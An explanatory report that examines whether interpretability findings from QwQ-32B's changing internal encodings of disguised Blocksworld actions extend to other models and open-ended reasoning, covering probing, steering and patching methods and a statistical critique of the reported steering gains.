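# Do interpretability findings from one model on a narrow planning task generalise to open-ended reasoning?

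## What is being asked, and what must a reader know first?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network arrives at its output, by examining the numbers inside the network as well as the text it produces. This report is about language models, which are networks that read a text and continue it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Engineers specify how such a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*), so researchers have to run experiments to find out what it has learned.

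Interpretability experiments are laborious, and many cover one model and one small task. The researchers pick a puzzle with a few rules, find a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tracks some part of the puzzle, alter the pattern and observe that the answers change. The question is what a successful experiment of this kind shows about a different model, or about the same model when it interprets a contract, weighs a diagnosis or repairs a program.

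The main case is *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026), which examines how the internal encoding of actions in QwQ-32B, an openly available model from 2025, changes while the model solves disguised block-stacking puzzles. Kharlapenko and colleagues expect the finding to hold for other planning puzzles with a fixed list of moves, such as the Towers of Hanoi, and leave less constrained domains to future work.

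### Two leaps

To support a claim about legal reasoning in general, that study's findings must hold in models other than QwQ-32B and on tasks other than block puzzles. Each condition needs its own evidence, because the findings could fail in another model on the same puzzles, or in QwQ-32B on a different task.

Equal success at one task doesn't guarantee that two models share a mechanism, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) asked three small models to complete sentences like "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to". All three ranked the right name above the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts. Xu then disabled groups of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token's position to another, to see which groups each model depends on. In Pythia 1B, disabling the heads that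 look at the preceding token lowered accuracy by 82 percentage points. Disabling the same type of head in OLMo 1B raised accuracy by 6 points. OLMo depended instead on heads that look at the repeated name, and disabling them lowered accuracy by 32 points. The third model, OLMoE, depended on heads that look at the correct answer, and lost 18 points without them. Disabling randomly chosen heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average in OLMo and by less than 1 in OLMoE. These are very small models, and larger ones may resemble each other more.

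A finding about one task can fail to generalise to another even within a single model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that reproduce a behaviour when the rest of the model is disabled. They score a circuit 1 if it does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than when the circuit is disabled too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for addition scored 0.92 on addition but −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box.

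Circuits can also fail to transfer between tasks much more alike than addition and boxes. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, complexity or subject of the same task and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. Each variant's circuit worked on the other in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits transferred, and in 7 neither did. They counted any loss larger than statistical noise as a failure, so some of these failures are mild, but others are large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task and 0.27 when the question concerned the eighth object.

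Both studies concern which components a model uses, while the QwQ-32B study concerns how a model encodes information, and that kind of finding may generalise better or worse. Barez and colleagues find decent evidence that separately trained models converge on similar algorithms, but weaker evidence that their internal encodings converge. They warn that if only the algorithms converge, even a complete understanding of one model may not apply to others.

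### Inside a language model

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes that list through a stack of layers, some sixty of them in QwQ-32B. Each layer reads the list and adds something to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, the arithmetic is

*h*ₗ = *h*ₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (MLP output),

where *h*ₗ is the list after layer *l*, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at one token. The numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which training has set.

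A representation is a pattern in the activations that stands for something, such as picking up a block. Researchers usually look for it as a vector, or direction, in the space of all possible activations. This simplification often works, but researchers know of concepts that a single direction can't capture.

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace, before it answers. When QwQ-32B solves one of the disguised puzzles, the trace typically runs to 15,000 or 20,000 tokens. The same word recurs many times in a trace that long, so a researcher can compare the model's activations at an early mention with those at a late one.

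### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read information from a model's activations. For example, the researcher might train it on activations from many prompts, each labelled with whether the model went on to refuse the request, and then test whether it can predict refusal on new prompts. If it can, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) showed that probes reliably recovered linguistic properties, such as the tense of a verb, from models that could not use those properties for their task.

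A probe can also score well by memorising its training examples if it is flexible enough, a problem Belinkov (2021) reviews in *Probing Classifiers*. The standard safeguard, from Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the real probe. If the difference is small, the real probe's high score is weak evidence about the model.

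To find out whether a model uses a representation, researchers have to change the representation and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Steering does this by adding a vector to the activations, or mixing one in, while the model runs. To study refusal, for example, a researcher can average the activations on prompts that the model refuses, subtract the average on prompts that it answers, and add the resulting vector while the model processes new prompts. If the model then refuses harmless requests that it would otherwise answer, the vector has a causal effect on refusal.

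Activation patching replaces a model's activations on one prompt with activations saved from another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". A researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. They then run it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrite the activations at one chosen layer with the saved ones, and measure how far the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the shift locates the parts of the model that handle the landmark, not those that handle English grammar.

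If copying activations from a good run into a spoiled run restores the right answer, those activations are sufficient for it. If copying activations from a spoiled run into a good run makes the answer wrong, the activations they replaced were necessary. Neither result implies the other. For example, when two components do the same job, either one may be sufficient while neither is necessary.

The limits of such experiments bear directly on the two leaps. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results are evidence only about behaviour on the prompts used. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about refusal. A successful intervention supports the claim that changing these activations changes refusal under the tested conditions, but it doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will operate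 against a new trick for getting round the model's safety training.

Even within the tested conditions, an effect may depend on the rest of the model staying the same. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally can't show whether its effect would survive a change in an earlier component. In 171 of 185 runs on three models, the interaction they had predicted between two components was over ten times more visible, in mean square, when they patched both together. But for one well-studied pair of attention heads in the small model GPT-2, the later head's effect changed by a median of under 3% when they altered the earlier one. So the usual assumption that an effect survives such changes can be reasonable, but researchers need to check it.

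Any intervention also needs a control, because altering a model's activations may change its answers regardless of what is added. In the QwQ-32B study, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that mixing in even random vectors at early layers improved the model's accuracy on the disguised puzzles. They attribute this to the disturbance weakening the misleading everyday meanings of the words. Without this control, they might have credited the gain to the representations they were studying.

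A random vector of matching length controls for the size of the intervention, but it is a rather weak control because it may not resemble anything the model produces. A shuffled control is stricter. The researcher pairs the real vectors with the wrong actions, so that the vector for stacking is applied at the word for picking up. If the correct pairing still does better, the advantage comes from matching each vector to its own action. Barez and colleagues list missing baselines, including random activations, as a common fault in the field.

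### Blocksworld and its disguise

Blocksworld is an old test problem from automated planning research. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in stacks, and one hand has to rearrange them into a given pattern, one block at a time. Five kinds of fact, called predicates, describe any situation completely: a block is on the table, a block is clear (nothing is on top of it, and it is not in the hand), the hand is empty, the hand is holding a block, or one block is on another.

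The planning task has four actions. Each has preconditions, which must be true before the action is possible, and effects, which make some facts true and others false.

| Action | Must be true first | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear, X is on the table, hand is empty | holding X | X is clear, X is on the table, hand is empty |
| Put down X | holding X | X is clear, X is on the table, hand is empty | holding X |
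| Stack X on Y | holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | holding X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty |

Nothing else about the blocks matters. Their colour, weight and purpose have no bearing on what a move does.

Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem as Blocksworld with different words. It comes from *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), a collection of planning tests for language models. In the original version, the actions are renamed so that "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". The facts are renamed too, so "on the table" becomes "planet", "clear" becomes "province", "hand empty" becomes "harmony", "holding" becomes "pain" and "on" becomes "craves". The prompt states all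 the rules in the new words, so a solver has all the information it needs.

Here is a short puzzle from that collection in both vocabularies. Block B is on block C, and the goal is to have C on B. (Two more blocks stand idle on the table.)

| Step | Plain move | Disguised move | Disguised facts about B, C and the hand afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | B craves C, planet C, province B, harmony |
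| 1 | Unstack B from C | Feast B from C | pain B, province C, planet C |
| 2 | Put down B | Succumb B | province B, planet B, province C, planet C, harmony |
| 3 | Pick up C | Attack C | pain C, province B, planet B |
| 4 | Stack C on B | Overcome C from B | C craves B, province C, planet B, harmony |

C can't be attacked at the start because attacking it requires province C, planet C and harmony, and province C is missing. In plain words, B is on top of C. Someone reading the plain version hardly has to think about this. In the disguised version, the same person has to check the rules, because the everyday meanings of "attack" and "craves" don't help.

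Valmeekam and colleagues note that the plain and disguised versions of a puzzle are identical to a conventional planning program, since it only manipulates symbols. Language models did much worse on the disguised versions. In tests from 2023, out of each set of 600 puzzles, GPT-4 solved 206 in plain wording, 26 with misleading words, and 12 with random strings in place of the words. The researchers took this as a sign that the model had been matching familiar patterns more than planning. Reasoning models do much better on the disguised puzzles, which is why their internals on this task were worth studying.

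A naming is one set of substitute words. Kharlapenko and colleagues made fourteen more namings, in which picking up a block is called, for example, "illuminate", "swim" or "prosecute". The rules are the same in all of them.

### What makes reasoning open-ended

Kharlapenko and colleagues chose Blocksworld because its fixed actions and strict rules give both the model and the researcher a clear set of concepts. These same features raise doubt about whether findings generalise to open-ended reasoning, where nobody has fixed in advance all the relevant concepts, permitted steps and standards of success. Blocksworld has five properties that open-ended tasks lack to varying degrees.

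1. A closed list of concepts. Four actions and five kinds of fact cover everything. The researchers could isolate what is peculiar to "pick up" by subtracting the average over all the actions, a calculation that presupposes a complete list. A doctor working through possible diagnoses has no such list, and the decisive idea may be one that nobody has mentioned yet.

2. A recognisable word for each concept. In the original disguise "attack" is the name for picking up, so a search for that word finds the places to measure. This is fragile even close to home. For ordinary Blocksworld the researchers left the five facts out of one comparison, because in plain English their words are much harder to pick out of a trace. A legal argument can turn on whether someone relied on a promise without ever using the word "relied".

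3. Complete rules. The table above settles what every move does, and with it what a correct representation of the move ought to contain. Programming languages come fairly close to this. Statutes leave words like "reasonable" for people to argue about.

4. A way to relabel the task without changing it. With fifteen namings, one can average the representation of an action over many of them, so that its role remains and its wording mostly cancels out. The result is a cross-naming vector. Renaming the variables in a program does something similar. Replace "fever" with "harvest" in a case history, however, and the medical knowledge that the case called on is gone.

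5. An automatic check of the answer. A program verifies each plan, so researchers can score hundreds of runs and detect a change of a few percentage points. Software tests do this for some code. Two competent lawyers may read the same contract differently, and no program will settle which of them is right.

Losing one of these properties can cause two different problems. Without a closed list of concepts and complete rules, the task itself changes, and a model may have no use for the mechanism it used in Blocksworld. The model could also still be using the mechanism, but the researcher has no good way to measure it without recognisable words, harmless relabelling and an automatic check. Failing to find the mechanism in a trace of legal reasoning would, on its own, be compatible with either explanation.

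## What did the Blocksworld study see inside the model?

In the observational half of their study, Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded QwQ-32B's activations, without altering them, while the model solved disguised puzzles. They wrote each of 300 four-block puzzles in all 15 namings. Claude, Anthropic's language model, helped them invent the new words. Each prompt contained the rules and one worked example.

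### How well the model does

| Model | Trained for reasoning? | Plain puzzles solved | Disguised puzzles solved (first naming) | Average tokens on disguised puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | no | 21% | 0% | 1,390 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | no | 40% | 2% | 1,142 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 92% | 18% | 3,837 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | yes | 81% | 8% | 8,500 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | yes | 66% | 10% | 10,636 |
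| Llama Nemotron Super 49B | yes | 48% | 19% | 9,200 |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 96% | 35% | 16,186 |

The first naming is the original one, which uses "attack" for picking up. QwQ-32B solves about a third of those puzzles (35% here, 33% in the study's breakdown by naming). Qwen's documentation, *QwQ-32B*, lists Qwen2.5-32B as the base model that was trained further to produce QwQ. That base model solves none of the same puzzles.

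Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that reasoning models consistently do better than ordinary ones. That is a bit too strong. GPT-4.1 wasn't trained as a reasoning model, yet on the disguised puzzles it beats both DeepSeek models and roughly matches Nemotron. (Nemotron's score on the plain puzzles is too low, because it often put correct answers in a format that the checking program couldn't read.)

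QwQ might also do better under other settings. The researchers used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, and capped each run at 24,576 tokens. Qwen advises against greedy decoding for this model because it can cause endless repetition. Some of the failures may therefore have come from repetition or the token limit rather than from misunderstanding the puzzle.

Disguising the wording of a problem hurts newer models less. On a different set of planning problems, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 205 tasks in standard wording and 152 in disguised wording, a drop of about a quarter. QwQ's drop is nearly two thirds.

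Kharlapenko and colleagues read traces by hand and describe a typical pattern. The model first compares the initial arrangement with the goal. Then, through the first half of the trace, it alternates between working backwards from the goal and trying out actions to see what they make possible. In the second half, it assembles sequences of actions, rebuilds them when it finds a conflict, and checks the final plan before answering.

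### Some disguises are much harder than others

Fifteen namings of the same puzzles allow a comparison that wasn't possible with the original benchmark. The researchers later added five more, which they used only to measure accuracy. Here is a selection from all twenty.

| Words for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| illuminate, silence, distill, divest | 47% |
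| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| chop, serve, season, taste | 27% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| harvest, ignite, carve, suspend | 11% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues think the puzzle is harder when its words belong together. They suggest that gardening or legal terms, unlike a loose collection of mystical words, form a coherent story of their own that the model has difficulty ignoring.

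The cooking naming fits this explanation poorly. It is the most coherent of all the namings, because its words for facts ("plated", "fresh", "simmering") come from the kitchen as well as its words for actions. Yet QwQ solves 27% of those puzzles, slightly more than its 25% average over the fourteen main namings that use real words. In the gardening and legal namings, only the actions fit the theme. The facts have names like "vortex" and "cipher" in the gardening version, and "nebula" and "molecule" in the legal one.

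Another possible explanation, though it doesn't fit every case, is that the hardest namings use words that mean nearly the opposite of the action. For example, "plant" stands for picking up and "harvest" for putting down, while "release" stands for picking up and "combine" for taking a block off a stack. A model that reverted to the everyday meanings would keep making the wrong move. But QwQ solves only 5% of the puzzles that use "connect" for stacking and "disconnect" for unstacking, where the everyday meanings are close to the actions.

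The made-up words, such as "flixate" and "grample", have no everyday meaning that could mislead the model. If misleading meanings were the main obstacle, puzzles with these names should be among the easiest, yet QwQ solves far fewer of them than of the two mystical versions. Nobody seems to have a full explanation of this pattern yet.

With the same model, puzzles and rules, the success rate ranges from 5% to 48% depending on the vocabulary. The size of that range matters more for the question of generalisation than its cause. Testing only the original naming would have given a poor idea of the results with other names. The 14% success rate with legal words does not measure legal reasoning, because "prosecute" still means picking up a block.

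### The random strings

The table above omits the third naming, which replaces the actions with the strings "tltezi", "jchntg", "deesdu" and "xavirm". QwQ solves 65% of these puzzles, more than under any other disguised naming, and its traces are far shorter, at about 2,000 tokens. In them, the model writes that the puzzle is Blocksworld and translates the strings back into ordinary moves.

Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that QwQ's training data included some version of the disguised puzzles. They left this naming scheme out of their analysis of activations because a model that translates the words at the outset doesn't need to work out their meanings gradually.

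Their inference is plausible, because Valmeekam and colleagues published random-string versions in PlanBench years before QwQ's release. Random strings also aren't easier for models in general, although QwQ did better on them than on the original disguise. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) used a new set of random strings to check whether models had seen the original disguise in training. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, fell from 52.8% on the original disguise to 37.3% on the new strings. *Knowledge Model Prompting Increases LLM Performance on Planning Tasks* (Goh, Kos and Goel, 2026) reports a baseline of 31.5% on a random-string version for o1-preview's successor, o1.

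QwQ had probably learned that puzzles of this form, with random strings for the actions, tend to be Blocksworld. It can't have memorised a translation of the strings in the third naming, because they were new. Plain Blocksworld is a textbook example, so QwQ could have recognised it from the rules alone, but then it should also have recognised the puzzle behind "flixate" and "grample". The researchers saw no such recognition in any naming but the third.

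Recognising the puzzle doesn't remove all of the difficulty. QwQ still scores well below 96% on disguised puzzles, the score it gets when they are worded plainly. GPT-4 solved only 10% of puzzles in the original disguise, even when its prompt explained what every disguised word stood for.

That explanation raises a doubt about the first naming, because QwQ-32B may already have known the translation. "Attack" and "feast" have been public since PlanBench appeared, and the 2024 paper printed the complete translation about six months before Qwen released the model. The traces give no sign that QwQ knew it. They run to some 16,000 tokens, and the model does better on two mystical namings that nobody had published. But a trace may omit information the model used, so QwQ could still have known the translation. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* similarly describes reasoning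 text in which Google's Gemini recognised four planning domains, and acknowledges that earlier exposure may have helped it. Still, thirteen of the fourteen namings left in the QwQ analysis were new, so memorised translations can't explain a pattern that appears in all of them.

### How the researchers turn a word into a vector

To follow an action, such as picking up, through a trace, Kharlapenko and colleagues need one vector that represents the action in a given naming, at a given layer and point in the trace. They build this vector in three stages.

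They begin by collecting mentions. For a point 7,000 tokens into the traces, they look at a short window of text just before it (100 tokens according to the description of the method, 200 according to the list of settings). Within that window they find every mention of the action's word, across a batch of 40 traces. A word may consist of several tokens, as "attack" does when the model reads it as "att" and "ack", and they include the token before it as well. They average the activations within each mention and then average over all mentions:

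*r*(*a*, *N*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ over *s* in *S* of [ (1/|*s*|) · Σ over *i* in *s* of *h*ᵢ ]

Here *a* is the action, *N* the naming, *S* the set of mentions, *s* the tokens of one mention, and *h*ᵢ the activations for token *i* at the chosen layer.

The result contains a great deal besides the action. It reflects that the text is a puzzle, that the word is a verb, and how far the trace has got. Most of this is common to all four actions, so the researchers subtract the average over the four, which is called centring:

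*c*(*a*, *N*) = *r*(*a*, *N*) − (1/4) · Σ over all actions *b* of *r*(*b*, *N*)

What remains is whatever distinguishes this action from the other three in the same naming. Part of that is its role in the puzzle and part is the everyday meaning of the word. To remove the wording, they average the centred vectors over all *n* namings, which gives the cross-naming vector:

*v*(*a*) = (1/*n*) · Σ over all namings *N* of *c*(*a*, *N*)

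As a toy example of the arithmetic, suppose each activation has two numbers instead of thousands, and there are two actions and two namings.

| Naming | Word | Action | Vector *r* | Centred vector *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | attack | pick up | (5, 3) | (2, 1) |
| A | succumb | put down | (1, 1) | (−2, −1) |
| B | illuminate | pick up | (−1, 4) | (2, −1) |
| B | silence | put down | (−5, 6) | (−2, 1) |

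In naming A, the average of the two vectors is (3, 2), and subtracting it from (5, 3) leaves (2, 1). In naming B, the average is (−3, 5), and subtracting it from (−1, 4) leaves (2, −1). Averaging the two centred vectors for picking up gives (2, 0). The second number, which differed between the namings, cancels out, leaving the first, which "attack" and "illuminate" share.

The researchers compare vectors by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the example, "attack" and "illuminate" have a similarity of 0.29 before centring and 0.60 after.

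In practice, the effects of wording won't cancel completely. Any feature that the fourteen substitute words for an action happen to share would survive the averaging, but a large shared feature is unlikely because the namings mix violent, mystical, legal and horticultural words.

### What changes in the course of a trace

The researchers repeated the extraction every 200 tokens at every layer, and present their main results for layer 40 of 64. They compared the first naming's vectors at four points (2,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 10,000 tokens) with the vectors from all other namings as those traces progressed.

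The similarity between vectors for different words that name the same action rises substantially, then levels off at about 7,000 tokens. Around that point, the model typically stops examining single actions and starts linking them into chains. However, vectors from the other namings do not become similar to the first naming's vectors from 2,000 tokens. This exception makes sense if "attack" still mostly has its everyday meaning at that stage. It also counts against the idea that all vectors simply become more similar as a text gets longer.

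The effect also depends on the layer. The researchers plotted the action vectors using principal component analysis, which projects them onto the two directions in which they vary most. In an early layer, the words form no clear groups by action. They separate between about layers 20 and 30, and by layer 40 the words for picking up are grouped together regardless of their everyday meaning.

A second analysis compares each naming's vectors with the cross-naming vectors from 7,000 tokens. Again, similarity for the same action rises and then levels off, while similarity between different actions becomes increasingly negative. Kharlapenko and colleagues interpret this as the model learning to tell the actions apart while it develops a shared encoding for each.

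The growing separation is much weaker evidence than it looks, because centring produces most of it. The four centred vectors of a naming always add up to zero, and so do the four cross-naming vectors. A vector that comes closer to one of them must therefore move away from the others on balance. If the vectors are equally long, a similarity of 0.6 with the matching action forces an average of −0.2 with the remaining three. So convergence and separation are largely one finding. (In the comparison with the first naming, similarity between different actions is about +0.2, which the researchers put down to stacking and unstacking resembling each other. Centred vectors would normally give a negative figure there as well, so it isn't clear how the two comparisons fit together.)

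The second comparison also slightly overstates the similarity, because the formula for the cross-naming average includes the naming being compared. Fourteen completely unrelated vectors of equal length would each have a similarity of 1/√14, or about 0.27, with their own average. The comparison between the first naming and the others doesn't have this flaw and shows the same rise, so the convergence looks sound.

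At the start of a plain Blocksworld trace, the vectors for "pick up" and the other ordinary words have almost no similarity with the cross-naming vectors, but the similarity increases substantially as the model works on the puzzle. Plain wording has no misleading meaning to overcome, so this increase suggests that QwQ builds up the cross-naming vector for picking up while working on this kind of puzzle, whether or not the wording is misleading, rather than just recovering the ordinary concept. On this basis, Kharlapenko and colleagues call the adaptation a fundamental mechanism of reasoning, but two versions of one puzzle are not enough to support that claim.

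The vectors' convergence is more certain than what they encode. They may capture what each action does, that is, which facts it needs and which it changes. They could also reflect which words tend to appear near each other. In every naming, the word for stacking tends to follow a word for picking up or unstacking, and it takes two blocks, while picking up takes one. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* shows for a simpler task that averaged vectors can acquire structure merely because attention mixes in neighbouring tokens, and the extraction here deliberately includes the token before each word.

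Convergence also does not distinguish success from failure. The researchers used traces from the full set of puzzles for these general comparisons, and QwQ gets about three quarters of the disguised ones wrong, so the vectors converge across traces that mostly end in a wrong answer or none. Plotting solved and unsolved puzzles separately would show whether the vectors converge further, or sooner, when the model succeeds.

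### The base model changes in nearly the same way

The study's title attributes these changing representations to reasoning models. To test whether they are unique to such models, Kharlapenko and colleagues had QwQ's base model read traces that QwQ had written. They then extracted vectors from both models at the same positions in those traces.

The base model's vectors converge across namings much as QwQ's do, but slightly more slowly. The researchers suspect this is because the base model is reading text unlike anything it would write. Both models' vectors also come to resemble those from plain Blocksworld to a similar degree. The researchers therefore describe the adaptation as a general property of large language models, and say reasoning models differ in that they produce texts long enough for it to happen.

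So reasoning training taught the model to write the kind of text in which it re-encodes "attack" as a puzzle move, rather than creating the ability to re-encode it. On its own, the base model stops working on a disguised puzzle after about 1,400 tokens on average, long before the vectors level off. Ward and colleagues, in 2025 work summarised by the research programme MATS, found a similar pattern for backtracking, where a model abandons a line of thought and tries another. They concluded that reasoning training repurposes representations already present in the base model.

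This result makes it more likely that the change occurs widely, since it doesn't depend on one company's method of training reasoning models. The evidence is limited, though, because QwQ started from the base model's weights. The result also weakens the case that the change explains why reasoning models plan better, because a model that solves none of these puzzles undergoes nearly the same change when given the right text.

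The base model scored zero on its own short attempts, so that score doesn't show that the changed vectors are useless to it. A fairer test would have it take over from QwQ partway through a trace and finish the plan. That may not be practical, because the base model broke down over such long texts when the researchers tried steering it on QwQ's traces. Besides new vectors for four words, reading a trace gives a model QwQ's failed plans and its deductions about which action undoes which, and the model could use those directly. The steering and patching experiments test whether the vectors themselves contribute to the solution.

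## Do the changed representations help the model solve the puzzles?

If QwQ-32B solves disguised puzzles partly because it re-encodes the action words, then supplying the late encoding early should raise its accuracy, and removing the encoding should lower it. Kharlapenko and colleagues tried both, and also overwrote the activations for each word with a vector common to all namings. All three experiments came out in the direction they expected, but the effects are small and one control result doesn't fit their account.

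### Adding late vectors early

For positive steering, the researchers extracted vectors 7,000 tokens into QwQ's traces on 40 puzzles it had solved. They then had the model reprocess the first 2,500 tokens of its traces on 100 other puzzles. At every word for an action or a fact between tokens 1,500 and 2,500, they mixed in the matching vector at one layer. The model then continued on its own, and a program checked its plan.

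The mixing takes two steps:

*h*′ = *s* · *h* + (1 − *s*) · *v*

*h*″ = *h*′ · ‖*h*‖ / ‖*h*′‖

Here *h* is the model's activations at the word, *v* is the vector, and ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. The researchers set *s* to 2/3, so the mixture is two parts original to one part vector. The second step restores the original length, so steering changes only the direction of the activations, turning them towards *v*. If *v* were as long as *h* and at right angles to it, steering would turn *h* by about 27 degrees. The real angle is probably smaller, because centring removes much of each activation and so shortens the vector.

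They compared in-naming vectors (the centred vectors from traces in the same naming), cross-naming vectors and, as a control, random vectors of the same length as the in-naming ones.

The study's opening diagram shows accuracy on the original disguise rising from 33% to as much as 43%. The average over the fourteen namings is far lower. The table below shows the results that the researchers tested statistically. The last column converts these results into numbers of puzzles, assuming exactly 100 puzzles per naming, or 1,400 attempts in all.

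| Layer | Vectors | Mean gain (points) | Standard error | *t* | One-sided *p* | Net extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | in-naming | 1.57 | 0.84 | 1.88 | 0.042 | 22 |
| 20 | cross-naming | 1.79 | 0.97 | 1.85 | 0.044 | 25 |
| 20 | random | −0.36 | 1.08 | −0.33 | 0.627 | −5 |
| 30 | in-naming | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.50 | 0.313 | 9 |
| 30 | cross-naming | 1.36 | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.139 | 19 |
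| 40 | in-naming | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.274 | 8 |
| 40 | cross-naming | 1.43 | 0.64 | 2.25 | 0.021 | 20 |
| 50 | in-naming | 0.36 | 1.01 | 0.35 | 0.365 | 5 |
| 50 | cross-naming | 0.93 | 0.61 | 1.53 | 0.075 | 13 |

The three conditions with a *p*-value below 0.05 have average gains of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Without steering, QwQ solves 25% of these puzzles on average, compared with 96% when they are written in plain wording, so the largest average gain closes about a fortieth of the gap.

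A small gain doesn't count heavily against the hypothesis. The steering affects 1,000 tokens of a trace that typically runs to 16,000, and the model would have developed similar vectors a few thousand tokens later anyway, so at best steering provides them earlier. Some of the gain might even come from finishing before the token limit. Comparing trace lengths with and without steering could show whether it does.

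### Why the gains for single namings look so large

The 43% comes from a list that gives, for each naming, the largest gain at any of four layers (20, 30, 40 and 50). For the original disguise, the best gain is 10 points with in-naming vectors and 11 with cross-naming vectors. For the gardening words it is 9 and 5 points, and for the legal words 0 and 2. These best gains average 3.9 and 4.0 points across all fourteen namings, more than twice the average at any single layer.

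Choosing the best of four results inflates the gain because it favours results that are high by chance. If steering had no effect, some layers would still score a few points higher and others a few points lower, and the best of the four changes would usually be positive.

The size of this inflation depends on how noisy each result is. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found a rule of thumb for the standard error of the difference between their scores:

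SE ≈ √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *N* the number of questions. QwQ with and without steering is a similar kind of pair. At 33% accuracy on 100 puzzles, the rule gives a standard error of 4.7 points. Across the fourteen namings, a typical value is 4.2.

Choosing the best of four layers would show an average gain even if the steering vectors had no effect. If the errors in the four layers were independent, the largest would average about 1.03 standard errors above zero, or about 4.3 points. But the layers share the same unsteered baseline, so their errors are correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the expected gain to about 3 points. The reported average best gains of 3.9 and 4.0 points lie between these two figures, so they add almost nothing to the evidence from the single-layer averages.

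The gain of 11 points on the original disguise is about 2.3 standard errors, but it is the highest of 56 results (fourteen namings at four layers), and the highest of 56 independent draws from pure noise would also be about 2.3 standard errors. The gain on the gardening words, from 5% to 14%, is harder to attribute to chance, because scores that close to zero vary less. However, those in-naming vectors may come from very few traces. The researchers expected 40 solved puzzles out of 200 based on an average accuracy of 20%, but a naming with 5% accuracy would supply only about ten.

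Some namings may respond to steering more than others, as Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest, but the gains vary between namings by about as much as Wang's rule predicts from noise alone.

The results are noisy even though the model always picks the most probable next token. Tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly equal tokens is ranked first, and everything after that token may then be different. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a small reasoning model with this kind of decoding under twelve hardware configurations. With the common 16-bit number format bfloat16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on one set of competition mathematics problems and about 1 point on MATH500, a larger set. Kharlapenko and colleagues noticed numerical instability in their own long traces, and used several namings partly to average it out.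 That is reasonable for the overall mean, but it doesn't help with the result for a single naming.

### Three results below 0.05

For each condition, the researchers treated each of the fourteen namings as one observation. They divided the mean gain by its standard error to get *t*, then calculated *p*, the probability of a *t* at least that high if the true mean gain were zero. The tests are one-sided, so they can detect only improvement. Two-sided tests would double the table's *p*-values for positive gains, and only cross-naming steering at layer 40 would stay below 0.05, at 0.042.

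Eight of the nine conditions use vectors taken from the model. With eight independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one *p*-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 8 = 0.00625.

The lowest *p*-value is 0.021, so none of the eight results is significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A condition would need a *t* of about 2.9 to be significant, and the highest is 2.25. In *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) list omitting this correction among the errors they often see in published papers.

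Bonferroni is conservative here, though. It keeps the risk of a false positive below 5% however the tests are related, and these tests are closely related because they use the same puzzles and baseline, and the cross-naming vectors are averages of the in-naming ones. When eight tests tend to succeed or fail together, there are fewer than eight separate chances of a fluke, so the corrected threshold is stricter than it needs to be. For the same reason, eight positive gains are weaker evidence here than eight independent successes would be, since one unlucky baseline run would raise all of them.

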